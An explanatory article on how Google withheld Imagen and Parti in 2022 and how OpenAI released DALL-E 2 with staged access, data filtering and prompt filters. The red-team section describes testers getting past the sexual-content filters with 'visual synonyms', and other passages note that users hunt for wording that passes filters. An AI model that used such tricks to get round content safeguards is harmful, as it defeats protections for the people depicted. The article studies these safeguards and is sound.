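# How Google and OpenAI held back text-to-image models in 2022, and what changed after Stable Diffusion

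## What could text-to-image models do in 2022, and how can such a model be released?

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description. The description, called a prompt, can be as short as "a corgi on a beach". Researchers had been building such programs since about 2015, but for years the pictures were small and often showed distorted objects in impossible places. In 2022 several developers reached near-photographic quality within a few months of one another.

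OpenAI, a San Francisco company with close ties to Microsoft, announced its model DALL-E 2 in April. Google described two models over the next few months, Imagen and then Parti. Midjourney, a small San Francisco laboratory, opened a service under its own name in July, and in August the start-up Stability AI and its partners published Stable Diffusion. Google released neither of its models. OpenAI admitted people to DALL-E 2 from a waitlist and restricted images of faces, while anyone could download and run Stable Diffusion. By the end of September, OpenAI had dropped its waitlist and begun to accept uploads of real faces.

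### How a diffusion model makes a picture

DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all use a technique called diffusion. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) reported high-quality pictures from it, and within two years it had become the usual basis for new text-to-image models.

Training starts with ordinary pictures. Software adds random noise to each picture over many small steps, until only static remains, like that on an untuned television. The neural network receives a noisy picture and the number of steps it has gone through, and learns to estimate the noise. Because the software added the noise, it can check each estimate against the right answer and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the next estimate is slightly better. After training on millions of pictures at every level of noise, the network can remove a little noise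 from almost any picture.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats until the image is clean. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce any number of results. The method was slow at first because every cycle runs the whole network again. In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) cut the number of cycles roughly tenfold with almost no loss of quality, an important gain for anyone hoping to offer the technique to the public.

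The program learns to follow a description from pictures with captions. During training, the network receives each caption, turned into numbers, along with the spoiled picture, and learns to clean the same static differently for "a red vase" and for "a dog". Developers strengthen this effect with a method called guidance. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper behind DALL-E 2, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) left out the caption half of the time during training so that the network could work with or without one. When the program makes a picture, it compares its estimates with and without the description and exaggerates the difference. Strong guidance makes the pictures more realistic but also more alike.

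DALL-E 2 has an extra stage. It relies on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that converts pictures and captions alike into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in such a way that a picture and a fitting caption end up with similar lists. One part of DALL-E 2 takes the caption and produces the embedding of a picture that would suit it; another part, a diffusion model, turns that embedding into the picture itself. With *y* for the caption, *z* for the picture's embedding and *x* for the finished picture, Ramesh and colleagues write this as

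P(*x* | *y*) = P(*x* | *z*, *y*) · P(*z* | *y*)

so that drawing a picture for a caption means drawing an embedding first and a picture second. The picture starts out at only 64 by 64 pixels. Two further diffusion models enlarge it, to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side. Stable Diffusion saves computing power by running the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, an approach that Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, treats as the more efficient successor to working on pixels directly.

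### From DALL-E to DALL-E 2

The first DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, worked much as a language model does and did not use diffusion. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) compressed each training picture into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each with one of 8,192 possible values, and put the caption in front. They then trained a network with 12 billion weights on 250 million pairs of images and text from the internet to predict the sequence one token at a time. Given only a caption, the network generated the tokens of a picture. The images were 256 by 256 pixels, and for most of the samples in the paper, the researchers generated 512 candidates and used a separate model to pick the one that best matched the caption.

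*Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022), a *Fortune* report on the launch of DALL-E 2, described the new system's images as photo-quality, with complex backgrounds, shadows and reflections, and the older system's as cartoonish, often against a plain background. DALL-E 2 also let users edit part of an image. For example, a user could draw a box around a dog's beret and type an instruction to make it red, without changing the rest of the picture.

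On its *DALL·E 2* product page, OpenAI reports that evaluators compared 1,000 images from each model and preferred DALL·E 2 to the original DALL·E 71.7% of the time for how well the picture matched its caption, and 88.8% of the time for photorealism. OpenAI also advertises four times the resolution, which means four times as many pixels along each side and sixteen times as many in all.

These are a company's figures about its own product, but the gap in photorealism is too large to dismiss. Most of that gap probably came from the switch to diffusion. In December 2021 OpenAI researchers had published GLIDE, a diffusion model without the extra CLIP stage. When Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL-E 2's method with GLIDE, raters found the two about equally realistic, choosing DALL-E 2's method 48.9% of the time, with a margin of error of about three points. DALL-E 2's method was clearly better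 on variety, where raters preferred it 70.5% of the time.

DALL-E 2 still made obvious mistakes. Asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, it often mixed up the colours. It could not reliably spell the words on a sign, and its images of busy scenes such as Times Square lacked detail, which Ramesh and colleagues attributed to the model generating a tiny image first and then enlarging it. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, an early user's account, describes repeated failed attempts to get an "Otto bicycle", an unusual vehicle that a friend wanted for a book cover, although the model could draw a recognisable chair in dozens of styles.

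These faults would do little to stop someone from making a believable fake photograph of a simple scene. Ramesh and colleagues warned that better pictures made the risks greater than GLIDE's, because generated images carry fewer signs of their origin as the technology matures. They added that the risk depends on the setting in which people use a model, including the safeguards and who has access.

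### Hosted access and open-weight release

Once trained, a text-to-image model is essentially a large file of weights plus some ordinary software to run it. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can make pictures with the model and alter it. The first DALL-E's weights took up about 24 gigabytes of memory, more than the 16 gigabytes on each of the graphics processors OpenAI used to train it. A developer that wants other people to use its model has to decide whether to give them the file.

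Under hosted access, the developer keeps control of the model. The user types a prompt into a website, the developer's servers generate a picture, and the website displays it. The developer can therefore block a prompt, an uploaded photograph or a finished image that breaks its rules. It can also log who asked for what and close the account of someone who keeps trying. If an unforeseen problem turns up, the developer can tighten the filter for every user the same day or switch the service off. In 2022, Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model, within three days of launch after critics pointed to the risk of disinformation.

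In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Users then generate images on their own computers, so the developer sees neither the prompts nor the results and cannot block anyone by closing an account. It can ship a safety filter with the model, but the filter is separate software that users can remove. It can take down its own download page, but it cannot delete the copies people have already made or stop them from fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a few pictures they choose, perhaps of a particular person. The developer can still use a licence to forbid certain uses, as Stability AI did, but a licence helps only if the developer learns of a breach and is willing to pay for a lawsuit.

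Hosting a model also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can study it only through the requests its owner permits, and one company decides for everyone what the model may draw. The owner's control is incomplete, since users share passwords and look for wording that gets past the filters.

### Six levels of access

A developer can keep a model secret, publish it as a file, or choose an option between the two. Irene Solaiman's 2023 paper, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts these options into six levels, drawing on releases from 2018 to 2022. Solaiman wrote it at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

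| Level | What people outside the developer get | Image generators at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No use of the model; at most an announcement or a paper | Imagen |
| Gradual or staged release | Access that grows in steps, with time between them to study misuse | Stable Diffusion |
| Hosted access | Use through the developer's own interface, with a prompt going in and a picture coming out | DALL-E 2, Midjourney |
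| Cloud-based or API access | A connection through which other firms' software can send requests, still under the developer's watch | None |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component, such as the training data | Craiyon, a weaker public model |
| Fully open | All components, including weights, code and training data | None |

The placements follow the method that each developer first used, and two of them soon went out of date. DALL-E 2 reached the API level on 3 November 2022, when OpenAI published *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Stable Diffusion, though famous for its openness, is placed among the staged releases because, according to Solaiman, Stability AI began with a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. After the official publication in August, the model belonged at least on the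 downloadable level, and it was the downloadable version that put pressure on competitors.

Solaiman presents the scale as a trade-off. Towards the closed end, the developer has the most control over risk, but few outsiders can examine the system and power is concentrated in a few rich companies. Towards the open end, more people can audit and adapt the model, but almost nobody can prevent misuse.

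### Access limits and content limits

The six levels do not specify who may use a model or what they may make with it. A hosted service can admit the whole public or only selected users, and Solaiman treats this gating as a separate decision. An access limit is a rule about who may use a model, such as a waitlist or a screening of applicants. A content limit is a rule about what anyone may make with it, such as a ban on violent images or on pictures of politicians. The press in 2022 tended to call DALL-E 2 "restricted" or "open" without distinguishing between the two kinds of limit.

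OpenAI limited both who could use DALL·E 2 and what they could do with it, and it changed the two limits at different speeds. OpenAI (2022) wrote in September that the first users were 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people. In May the company began admitting up to 1,000 more each week, while still asking users not to share realistic images that included faces (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). At 1,000 a week, admitting a million people would have taken about 19 years. But on 20 July OpenAI said it would invite a million people over the coming weeks (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). In the same announcement, it said it would still reject uploads that contained realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures.

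Publishing a model's weights removes access limits, because nobody controls who downloads the file. Content limits can remain as a filter included with the software, which some users may never change but anyone determined can delete. Even on a hosted service, content limits are harder to apply than a waitlist, which only requires counting accounts. A filter has to classify images, and Solaiman notes that software may fail to distinguish sexual content from other nudity, or a consensual image from one that its subject never agreed to.

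### Dates, April to November 2022

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 and opens it to selected testers |
| 18 May | OpenAI announces the admission of up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist |
| May | Google publishes its paper on Imagen |
| 12 July | Midjourney opens its public beta |
| 20 July | OpenAI moves DALL-E 2 into beta and starts to invite one million people |
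| August | Stability AI and its partners publish the weights of Stable Diffusion |
| August | OpenAI adds outpainting, which extends a picture beyond its original borders |
| September | OpenAI allows uploads of real faces |
| 28 September | OpenAI removes the waitlist |
| 3 November | OpenAI opens the DALL-E API in public beta |

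## Why did Google not release Imagen and Parti?

Google announced Imagen on 23 May 2022, nearly seven weeks after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. It announced Parti the following month. In Google's own tests, both models scored better than DALL-E 2. Google published a detailed paper on each model but did not let the public use either. Its researchers gave four main reasons: possible misuse, the content of the training data, social bias and poor pictures of people.

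### How Imagen works

Imagen is a diffusion model, like DALL-E 2, but it handles the prompt differently. DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) instead used T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion weights trained only on text. They kept it frozen, leaving its weights unchanged while they trained the rest of the system.

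T5-XXL turns the prompt into a sequence of embeddings, and a diffusion model with 2 billion weights uses them to make a small picture. Two smaller diffusion models then enlarge it in the same steps as DALL-E 2. They also receive the embeddings, so the detail they add fits the prompt. Saharia and colleagues found that a larger language model improved the results much more than a larger image model did.

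They also fixed a fault in guidance, the method that exaggerates the difference a prompt makes. Write *ε*₁ for the network's estimate of the noise with the prompt and *ε*₀ for its estimate without. The program then uses

*ε* = *w* · *ε*₁ + (1 − *w*) · *ε*₀

where *w* is the strength of the guidance, and *w* = 1 turns it off. Larger values make the picture fit the prompt better, but they push pixel values outside the range from −1 to 1 that the training pictures used, and the colours become garish. With "dynamic thresholding", the program takes a high percentile of the pixel values at each step, ignoring their signs, and calls it *s*. If *s* is greater than 1, the program clips every pixel to the range from −*s* to *s* and divides by *s*. Imagen can then use strong guidance and still produce natural-looking pictures.

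### How Parti works

In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) returned to the approach of the first DALL-E on a larger scale. Their model, Parti, predicts a picture's tokens in order from the caption, much as a language model predicts words, instead of using diffusion. Other software converts the tokens into an image and enlarges it.

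Yu and colleagues trained four versions of Parti, with between 350 million and 20 billion weights, and the pictures improved with each increase in size. The largest version could often write a short message correctly, such as "Welcome Friends!" on a sign held by a kangaroo. It still could not reliably draw the right number of objects when a prompt asked for more than seven, and it tended to draw bananas when a prompt asked for a plate with no bananas on it.

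### How good the pictures were

Both teams reported a figure called the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced for an earlier family of image generators. It measures how far a large set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, and lower is better. An image-recognition network called Inception converts every picture into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. Software then works out the average of those lists for each set, and how the numbers vary together. With *μ* and *Σ* for the average and the covariance of the real pictures, and *m* and *S* for those of the generated ones,

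FID = |*μ* − *m*|² + Tr(*Σ* + *S* − 2(*ΣS*)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The usual test uses 30,000 captions from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. Yu and colleagues list these scores for models that had not trained on COCO, along with two sets of real photographs for comparison:

| Pictures | FID on COCO |
|---|---|
| Real photographs picked at random from COCO's training set | 2.47 |
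| Parti | 7.23 |
| Imagen | 7.27 |
| DALL-E 2 | 10.39 |
| GLIDE | 12.24 |
| Real photographs from Parti's training data, matched to each caption by a search | 17.97 |

The real photographs in the bottom row score far worse than Parti's generated images, which is a reason to be cautious about the measure. Yu and colleagues attributed the poor score to repetition. When they ran the same kind of search over COCO's own training photographs, 30,000 captions returned only 17,782 different pictures. Contrary to the score, human raters picked the retrieved photograph as more realistic than Parti's image 54.8% of the time.

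The small difference between Parti's and Imagen's FID scores doesn't show which model is better. Parti made 16 pictures for each caption and a second model chose the best, whereas Saharia and colleagues used random samples from Imagen. FID also depends on how researchers run the test. For example, the first DALL-E has a score of 17.89 in the Imagen paper and about 28 in the Parti paper.

Saharia and colleagues showed people an Imagen picture beside the real COCO photograph for the same caption and asked which looked more real. People chose Imagen's picture 39.5% of the time (39.2% in the paper's text), where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. Raters also judged how well the caption described each picture, and Imagen scored 91.4 out of 100 against 91.9 for the real photographs. Saharia and colleagues also assembled DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts, and raters preferred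 Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's both for realism and for how well they matched the prompt. Google chose the prompts and ran the comparison, so the result should be read with some caution, but Imagen was clearly a serious competitor.

### Google's stated reasons

The Imagen team wrote on its Google Research project page, "At this time we have decided not to release code or a public demo." Yu and colleagues withheld Parti's models, code and data.

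Saharia and colleagues named harassment and the spread of misinformation as possible misuses. Yu and colleagues specifically named deepfakes, because they thought Parti's pictures could pass for photographs. They suggested an invisible watermark so that people could check whether a picture came from Parti, but conceded that it would not protect people whose likenesses were used without consent.

The training data was a more immediate problem. Imagen was trained on about 860 million image-text pairs, about 400 million of which came from LAION-400M, a public dataset gathered from the web. Abeba Birhane and colleagues had audited that dataset and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Saharia and colleagues wrote that they considered Imagen unsuitable for public use partly because of this finding. Parti's main training data had been heavily filtered for sexual content, but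 Yu and colleagues later added LAION-400M. This improved Parti's performance but also led it to produce unsuitable images in some contexts.

That trade-off is defensible for a research prototype. Still, the researchers' own choice created part of the obstacle to release, and they could have trained a version without the collection. Cleaner training images would not have solved every problem, because Imagen's language model was also trained on uncurated web text.

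Saharia and colleagues reported that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match occupations to Western gender stereotypes. They described their tests as small and preliminary, published no numerical results, and noted that researchers had few methods for measuring bias in text-to-image models. Yu and colleagues also tested Parti informally, and found that prompts about wedding clothes seemed to favour stereotypically female, Western outfits. It is hard to tell from these tests how biased the models were, or whether they were any worse than DALL-E 2.

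The poor quality of Imagen's pictures of people was the only problem the team measured itself. When Saharia and colleagues left out captions that mentioned people, raters' preference for Imagen's pictures rose from 39.5% to 43.9%. Yu and colleagues said Parti was not intended for making images of people. Many of their demonstrations instead showed animals, such as a raccoon in a top hat and a wombat in a Hawaiian shirt.

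A model that draws people badly is a poor product, but it is also less useful for faking photographs. Further research could improve the faces, and perhaps reduce the bias, but better faces would increase the risk of deepfakes. Google therefore could not expect a better model alone to resolve all its objections to a release. It would also need filters, or rules about who could use the model and for what.

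### A decision without a date or a test

Saharia and colleagues promised to explore "a framework for responsible externalization", meaning a way to let outsiders audit Imagen without opening it to everyone. Google Research wrote on Parti's project page that it would not release the model "without further safeguards in place". It planned to measure bias more carefully, filter prompts and generated images, and recalibrate the model. Google's blog post *How AI creates photorealistic images from text* went further and stated a goal of bringing "user experiences based on these models to the world".

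So Google intended to release something eventually, but none of these statements included a date or a test that the models had to pass. If Google had promised to open a demonstration once its filters blocked a certain share of sexual images, outsiders could have asked about progress and objected to a release that came too early. Google also did not tie its decision to what other developers did, although Yu and colleagues mentioned the intense interest among research groups and the fast pace of development. The words "at this time" left the company free to change its mind for any reason.

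The Imagen and Parti teams also did not explain why they had rejected a limited release. Saharia and colleagues weighed the benefits of outside auditing against the risks of "unrestricted open-access". But OpenAI was already running a hosted service with a waitlist and content rules, and a few hundred invited testers could have supplied some of the auditing that Google said it valued. Most of Google's reasons for withholding the models apply less strongly to such a service. Bias, for instance, does much less damage among testers who are looking for it than among millions of ordinary users.

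Google gave the public a picker on Imagen's website. Engadget's *Google claims its text-to-image AI delivers 'unprecedented photorealism'* reported that visitors could build a description from preset phrases, choosing a photo or an oil painting, then an animal, its clothes, an activity and a place. The menu included no people and allowed 360 combinations, few enough that Google could have made and checked every picture in advance. Engadget also pointed out that Google had selected the examples on the site, so they might not represent the model's usual output.

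### What outsiders rebuilt

Google was far more open about its methods. Both papers give the sizes of the networks and the main training settings. Google also released its test prompts, including PartiPrompts, a set of more than 1,600 that Yu and colleagues had assembled. But it did not release the weights, the code or its private training data. Anyone who wanted to build their own Imagen had to write the software, gather hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and pay for the computing. Google had used 256 of its specialised TPU v4 chips to train Imagen's first stage alone.

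Writing the software for these models was easier than training them. On 23 May 2022, the day Google announced Imagen, a programmer known as lucidrains opened a public project to reimplement it, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The project's GitHub page, *imagen pytorch*, lists the main components from the paper, including the T5 language model and the clipping of pixel values, and includes an invitation to volunteers to help with a replication by the LAION community. A couple of months after the announcement, AssemblyAI published a tutorial on building a small version called MinImagen. A software package for Parti also appeared on PyPI, listed as *Parti*. But an untrained network produces only noise, so none of this code could match Google's pictures until someone paid to train it on a large scale.

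DeepFloyd, a research laboratory belonging to Stability AI, reproduced Imagen's design in a model called IF and titled its software package "Imagen Free". Like Imagen, IF has a frozen T5 language model and three stages, at 64, 256 and 1,024 pixels. The Decoder's *DeepFloyd IF is a crazy good text to image model* reported that it trained on about 1.2 billion images and reached an FID of 6.66, slightly better than Imagen's. DeepFloyd reported its own score, and such a small difference in FID does not establish that IF made better pictures. Stability AI released IF under a licence for non-commercial research. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepFloyd* entry dates the release to April 2023, about eleven months after Google's paper. Researchers outside Google could then use a model with Imagen's design and roughly its measured quality.

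One idea from the Imagen paper, the use of a frozen text encoder, spread much faster. Within three months of Imagen's announcement, it was part of a model anyone could download. Stability AI and its partners published the weights of that model, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, and a copy of its model card in Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 4* credits the Imagen paper with the suggestion. The borrowing was limited, since Stable Diffusion's encoder is a version of CLIP and not T5.

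### Other possible motives

Google may have had reasons it did not publish, and the best supported is that it had no product ready. Saharia and colleagues wrote that their main aim with Imagen was to advance research and that applications for end users were largely out of scope. Yu and colleagues called Parti a research prototype. Withholding the models was therefore easier than cancelling a planned launch would have been. But the lack of a product cannot be the whole explanation, because a public demonstration does not require a finished product, and OpenAI had opened DALL-E 2 to testers as a research preview.

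The evidence only partly supports commercial secrecy as the reason. Google withheld its code and private data, which would have been valuable to a rival, but published the most useful findings almost at once. The researchers were also on good terms with their competitors. Saharia and colleagues thanked OpenAI researchers for supplying samples from GLIDE and allowing the use of samples from DALL-E 2, and Yu and colleagues thanked Aditya Ramesh of the DALL-E 2 team for advice on testing.

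Google was plausibly worried about its reputation, and several of its choices are consistent with that. It put a visible watermark on the pictures it released and offered the public a picker with no people in it. But a company worried about harm to others would do the same, so these choices don't show which concern mattered more.

Direct evidence for a legal motive is weaker still. Saharia and colleagues acknowledged criticism of using people's data without their awareness or consent, and Yu and colleagues raised the unauthorised use of a person's likeness. Both teams treated these as ethical problems, and neither gave copyright or the risk of a lawsuit as a reason for withholding its model. The omission is not strong evidence against a legal motive, since a company has little to gain from discussing possible liabilities in a research paper.

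## How did OpenAI restrict DALL-E 2 at launch, and did the restrictions work?

OpenAI chose a limited release, an option Google's researchers had not discussed. At first it let only a few hundred outsiders use DALL-E 2, and it monitored what they made. When it announced the model on 6 April 2022, it also published *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*, a system card, which is a document describing an AI system's risks and the developer's measures against them. In a sentence reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, OpenAI warned that without enough safeguards such models could produce many kinds of deceptive and harmful content, and could affect how much people trust pictures in general.

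OpenAI removed some pictures from DALL-E 2's training data, chose who could use the model, blocked certain prompts and uploads, asked users not to share realistic faces, and closed the accounts of people who broke the rules. No single safeguard had to be perfect, because a later one might catch what an earlier one missed.

### The red team

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers, known as a red team, to look for faults in DALL-E 2 and ways it could be misused, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told KQED, a public broadcaster in California, that the company had worked with people from universities and civil society organisations before the launch. Their work covered disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful images of children.

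The testers found at least one serious gap. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how they got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like what is forbidden. For example, a filter that blocks the word "blood" may accept a prompt for a pool of ketchup. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system, but the paper doesn't report how often the trick worked before or after that.

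The red team also advised OpenAI to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. It had been less careful with GPT-3, its earlier text generator. Vox reported that OpenAI had let selected companies use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still studying its bias against Muslims and other groups. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said in 2021 that perhaps that order should change for future models.

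OpenAI tested DALL-E 2 before launch but did not fix everything the testers found. WIRED, as quoted in Screenshot Media's *AI art generator DALL·E mini is spewing awfully racist images*, reported that early tests by OpenAI and the red team showed that DALL-E 2 generated images of white men by default, oversexualised women and reinforced racial stereotypes. OpenAI's system card included examples, among them pictures of lawyers and flight attendants.

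Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, defended releasing a model with known faults, telling Vox that letting a limited group use it shows researchers problems they could not have foreseen. The Vox article questioned whether this justified a launch, since researchers already knew of many problems. Brundage's argument is more convincing for misuse than for bias, because users invent tricks that no tester has thought of, but OpenAI could have measured stereotypes itself by running thousands of prompts.

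### Filtering the training data

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Before training, it tried to remove images with sexual content or graphic violence. A model trained on few such images is less likely to generate them by accident, and less able to generate them even when a prompt gets past every later filter.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, staff defined each category, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained a classifier, a program that sorts images. To make it raise fewer false alarms, they then had people check pictures it had flagged. To make it miss fewer pictures, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data and noted which violent or sexual images they tended to overlook. It then searched the whole collection for similar images and had people label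 them.

OpenAI set the classifiers to catch nearly all the unwanted pictures, even if that meant removing many harmless ones. It reasoned that training a model on more material later is much easier than removing what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of its earlier model GLIDE with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When prompted for explicit or violent content, the filtered copy generally produced less explicit and less violent pictures. It also produced fewer pictures of women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced mostly men, and the filtered copy produced men almost exclusively.

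OpenAI suggested two reasons why filtering removed more images of women than of men. Even if a dataset contains as many women as men, more of the pictures of women may be sexualised, so a filter for sexual content removes more of them. The classifiers used for filtering may also have been biased. To measure the effect, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent, while "man" became only 6% less frequent.

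If the two words had started out equally common, those losses would have reduced the share of "woman" from 50% to about 48%, a small shift compared with the result for "a ceo". The filters may have removed pictures of women at a higher rate in some categories than in others, or the model may have exaggerated a slight imbalance in its data.

OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats but 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. If the training software counts each error on a dog picture twice, the model learns as though cats and dogs were still equally common.

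Nobody could sort hundreds of millions of pictures into such groups by hand, so OpenAI trained another classifier to do the work. It received equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset and estimated which of the two each picture came from. The weight of a picture *x* was then

*w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, because pictures like it are four times as common in that set as in the filtered one.

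OpenAI kept this classifier simple because a very powerful one could have learned exactly which pictures the filters removed. It would then have given every remaining picture the same weight and corrected nothing. A simpler classifier recognises only broad kinds of picture, so if the filters removed many pictures of women, it raises the weight of the ones left.

With the weights applied, "woman" was only 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered captions, and "man" was 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's post swaps the two words. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* has them in the right order.) OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE further with the weights, and its pictures came much closer to the unfiltered copy's on the prompts that had shown the problem.

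This was a real but limited improvement. OpenAI aimed only to undo the bias that its filters had added, so even a perfect match to the unfiltered copy would still have favoured men for "a ceo". The percentages also describe words in captions rather than people in DALL-E 2's pictures. And giving extra weight to remaining pictures cannot restore the variety of those the filters removed.

OpenAI also changed the training data to stop the model from copying images. Earlier internal models had sometimes reproduced a training image exactly, which could infringe copyright or expose a private photograph. When OpenAI generated images for 50,000 training captions, it found a few hundred true copies, all of images with many near-duplicates in the data.

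OpenAI sorted the dataset into groups of similar pictures and looked for duplicates only within each group, because comparing every picture with every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. On a sample, one sorting found 85% of the duplicate pairs, and five different sortings together found 97%. Almost a quarter of the dataset was redundant. A model trained without the duplicates copied nothing when OpenAI repeated the test, and human raters slightly preferred its pictures.

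*The Myth of Culturally Agnostic AI Models* (2022) argues that removing repeated images from training data breaks many culturally specific associations between words and pictures. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion produced different kinds of picture for the prompt "Songs of faith and devotion", the title of a Depeche Mode album, and only Stable Diffusion tended to preserve such associations. Losing them was probably acceptable for the sake of preventing copies, but it affected every user, including those who would never have misused the model. The paper also traces OpenAI's idea of appropriate content to the outlook of Western, mostly Silicon Valley, companies.

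### Admission by invitation and waitlist

Using DALL-E 2 required an account. Soon after the launch, Vox reported about 400 users, all limited to non-commercial purposes. They included OpenAI's employees and board members as well as selected academics and artists, which may explain why Vox's count is higher than the 200 first users OpenAI mentioned in September.

Everyone else could join the waitlist. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists email verification and a statement of intentions among the requirements. A dishonest applicant could easily invent a harmless purpose. Limiting access to a few hundred people was a stronger protection, because OpenAI's staff could follow them closely and many had a professional reputation to lose.

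Selecting users this way also limited what OpenAI could learn. Invited artists were unlikely to behave like anonymous members of the public, and people who wanted to make abusive pictures had little chance of getting in. A preview with few incidents could therefore show that the safeguards worked for cooperative users, but not that they would withstand a determined attack. The red team partly made up for this, but its 23 members could not try everything that a million users would.

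### Filters on prompts and uploads

Once admitted, users had to follow a content policy. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) reproduces the version in force in July 2022. It required images to be "G-rated" (the American film rating for all ages) and barred any that could cause harm. OpenAI then listed eleven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, public and personal health, and spam.

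Some of the restricted categories were very broad. *DALL·E 2 Prompt Engineering Guide* (rendo1, 2022) summarises the political category as politicians, ballot boxes, protests and anything else that might influence the political process. The health category covered the treatment and prevention of disease. Users could not upload a picture of any person to change it. Smithsonian Magazine's *What Do Wall-E and Salvador Dali Have in Common* reported at the launch that users also could not request a recognisable person by name.

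Software enforced part of the policy. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI filtered prompts for explicit content and the names of celebrities, then checked the images for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. The second check matters because a harmless prompt can produce an unsuitable picture and a visual synonym may pass the first check. OpenAI at first relied at least partly on the written rule to control uploads. During the preview, it began automatically rejecting uploads with realistic faces, as it announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

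The filters also blocked legitimate work. When Grimm received access in late July, his first prompt was "The crucified pope, painting by Francis Bacon", which combines two themes Bacon is famous for. DALL-E 2 returned only a warning that the request might break the content policy and that further violations could lead to automatic suspension. The warning did not identify the rule or word that triggered it.

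Grimm argues that users could not judge what was allowed because the rules were so broad, ignored context and came without reasons. Since most political or medical pictures harm nobody, he suspects that OpenAI was protecting its own reputation more than the public. It is just as plausible that OpenAI banned whole subjects because a filter cannot easily tell a deceptive picture of a protest from an honest illustration of one. But the bans also ruled out satire and posters about vaccination.

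Grimm is one user writing openly about his irritation, and he used DALL-E 2 after the first preview period. His account shows that the filters made mistakes, but not how often. OpenAI didn't publish an error rate in its May update either, so outsiders could not tell how many harmless prompts the filters blocked for each harmful one.

The filters also missed some content they were meant to block. Kamachee and colleagues cite later research in which people got DALL-E 2 to produce some sexual content despite the safeguards, but they know of no evidence that anyone used it successfully and on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people without consent. That lack of evidence is the best available sign that the restrictions prevented serious harm. It is not conclusive, because victims often cannot tell which program made a picture and only OpenAI held the full records. Still, a large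 trade in such images would have been hard to hide, and OpenAI's next update could have blocked any reliable method a user found.

### Realistic faces

OpenAI had particular difficulty with faces. It says on its product page that it used "advanced techniques" to prevent realistic pictures of real people's faces, including those of public figures, but does not explain them there. These techniques did not cover faces that the model invented, so OpenAI asked early users not to share any photorealistic picture that included a face.

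The request covered only sharing, so users could still make the pictures and look at them. Jang presented it in May as part of OpenAI's effort to understand and reduce the biases that DALL-E 2 had learned from its training data. She did not mention deepfakes in that explanation, although the request would limit those too. Even an invented face can support a false story or a fake social media account.

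At least some users complied. In *Playing with DALL·E 2*, an early user describes removing an image after noticing that the guidelines barred sharing realistic human faces. Jang wrote that OpenAI believed the practice had effectively limited potential harm and planned to continue it as more people joined. She did not say how many users followed the request or how many faces users shared despite it.

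Stereotypes are easiest to see in pictures of people, which the request led users to keep to themselves. The public mostly saw otters, dinosaurs and dogs in berets, and so probably got too favourable an impression of the model. OpenAI could still learn about the bias because it asked users to flag problematic pictures, but outsiders had little to examine.

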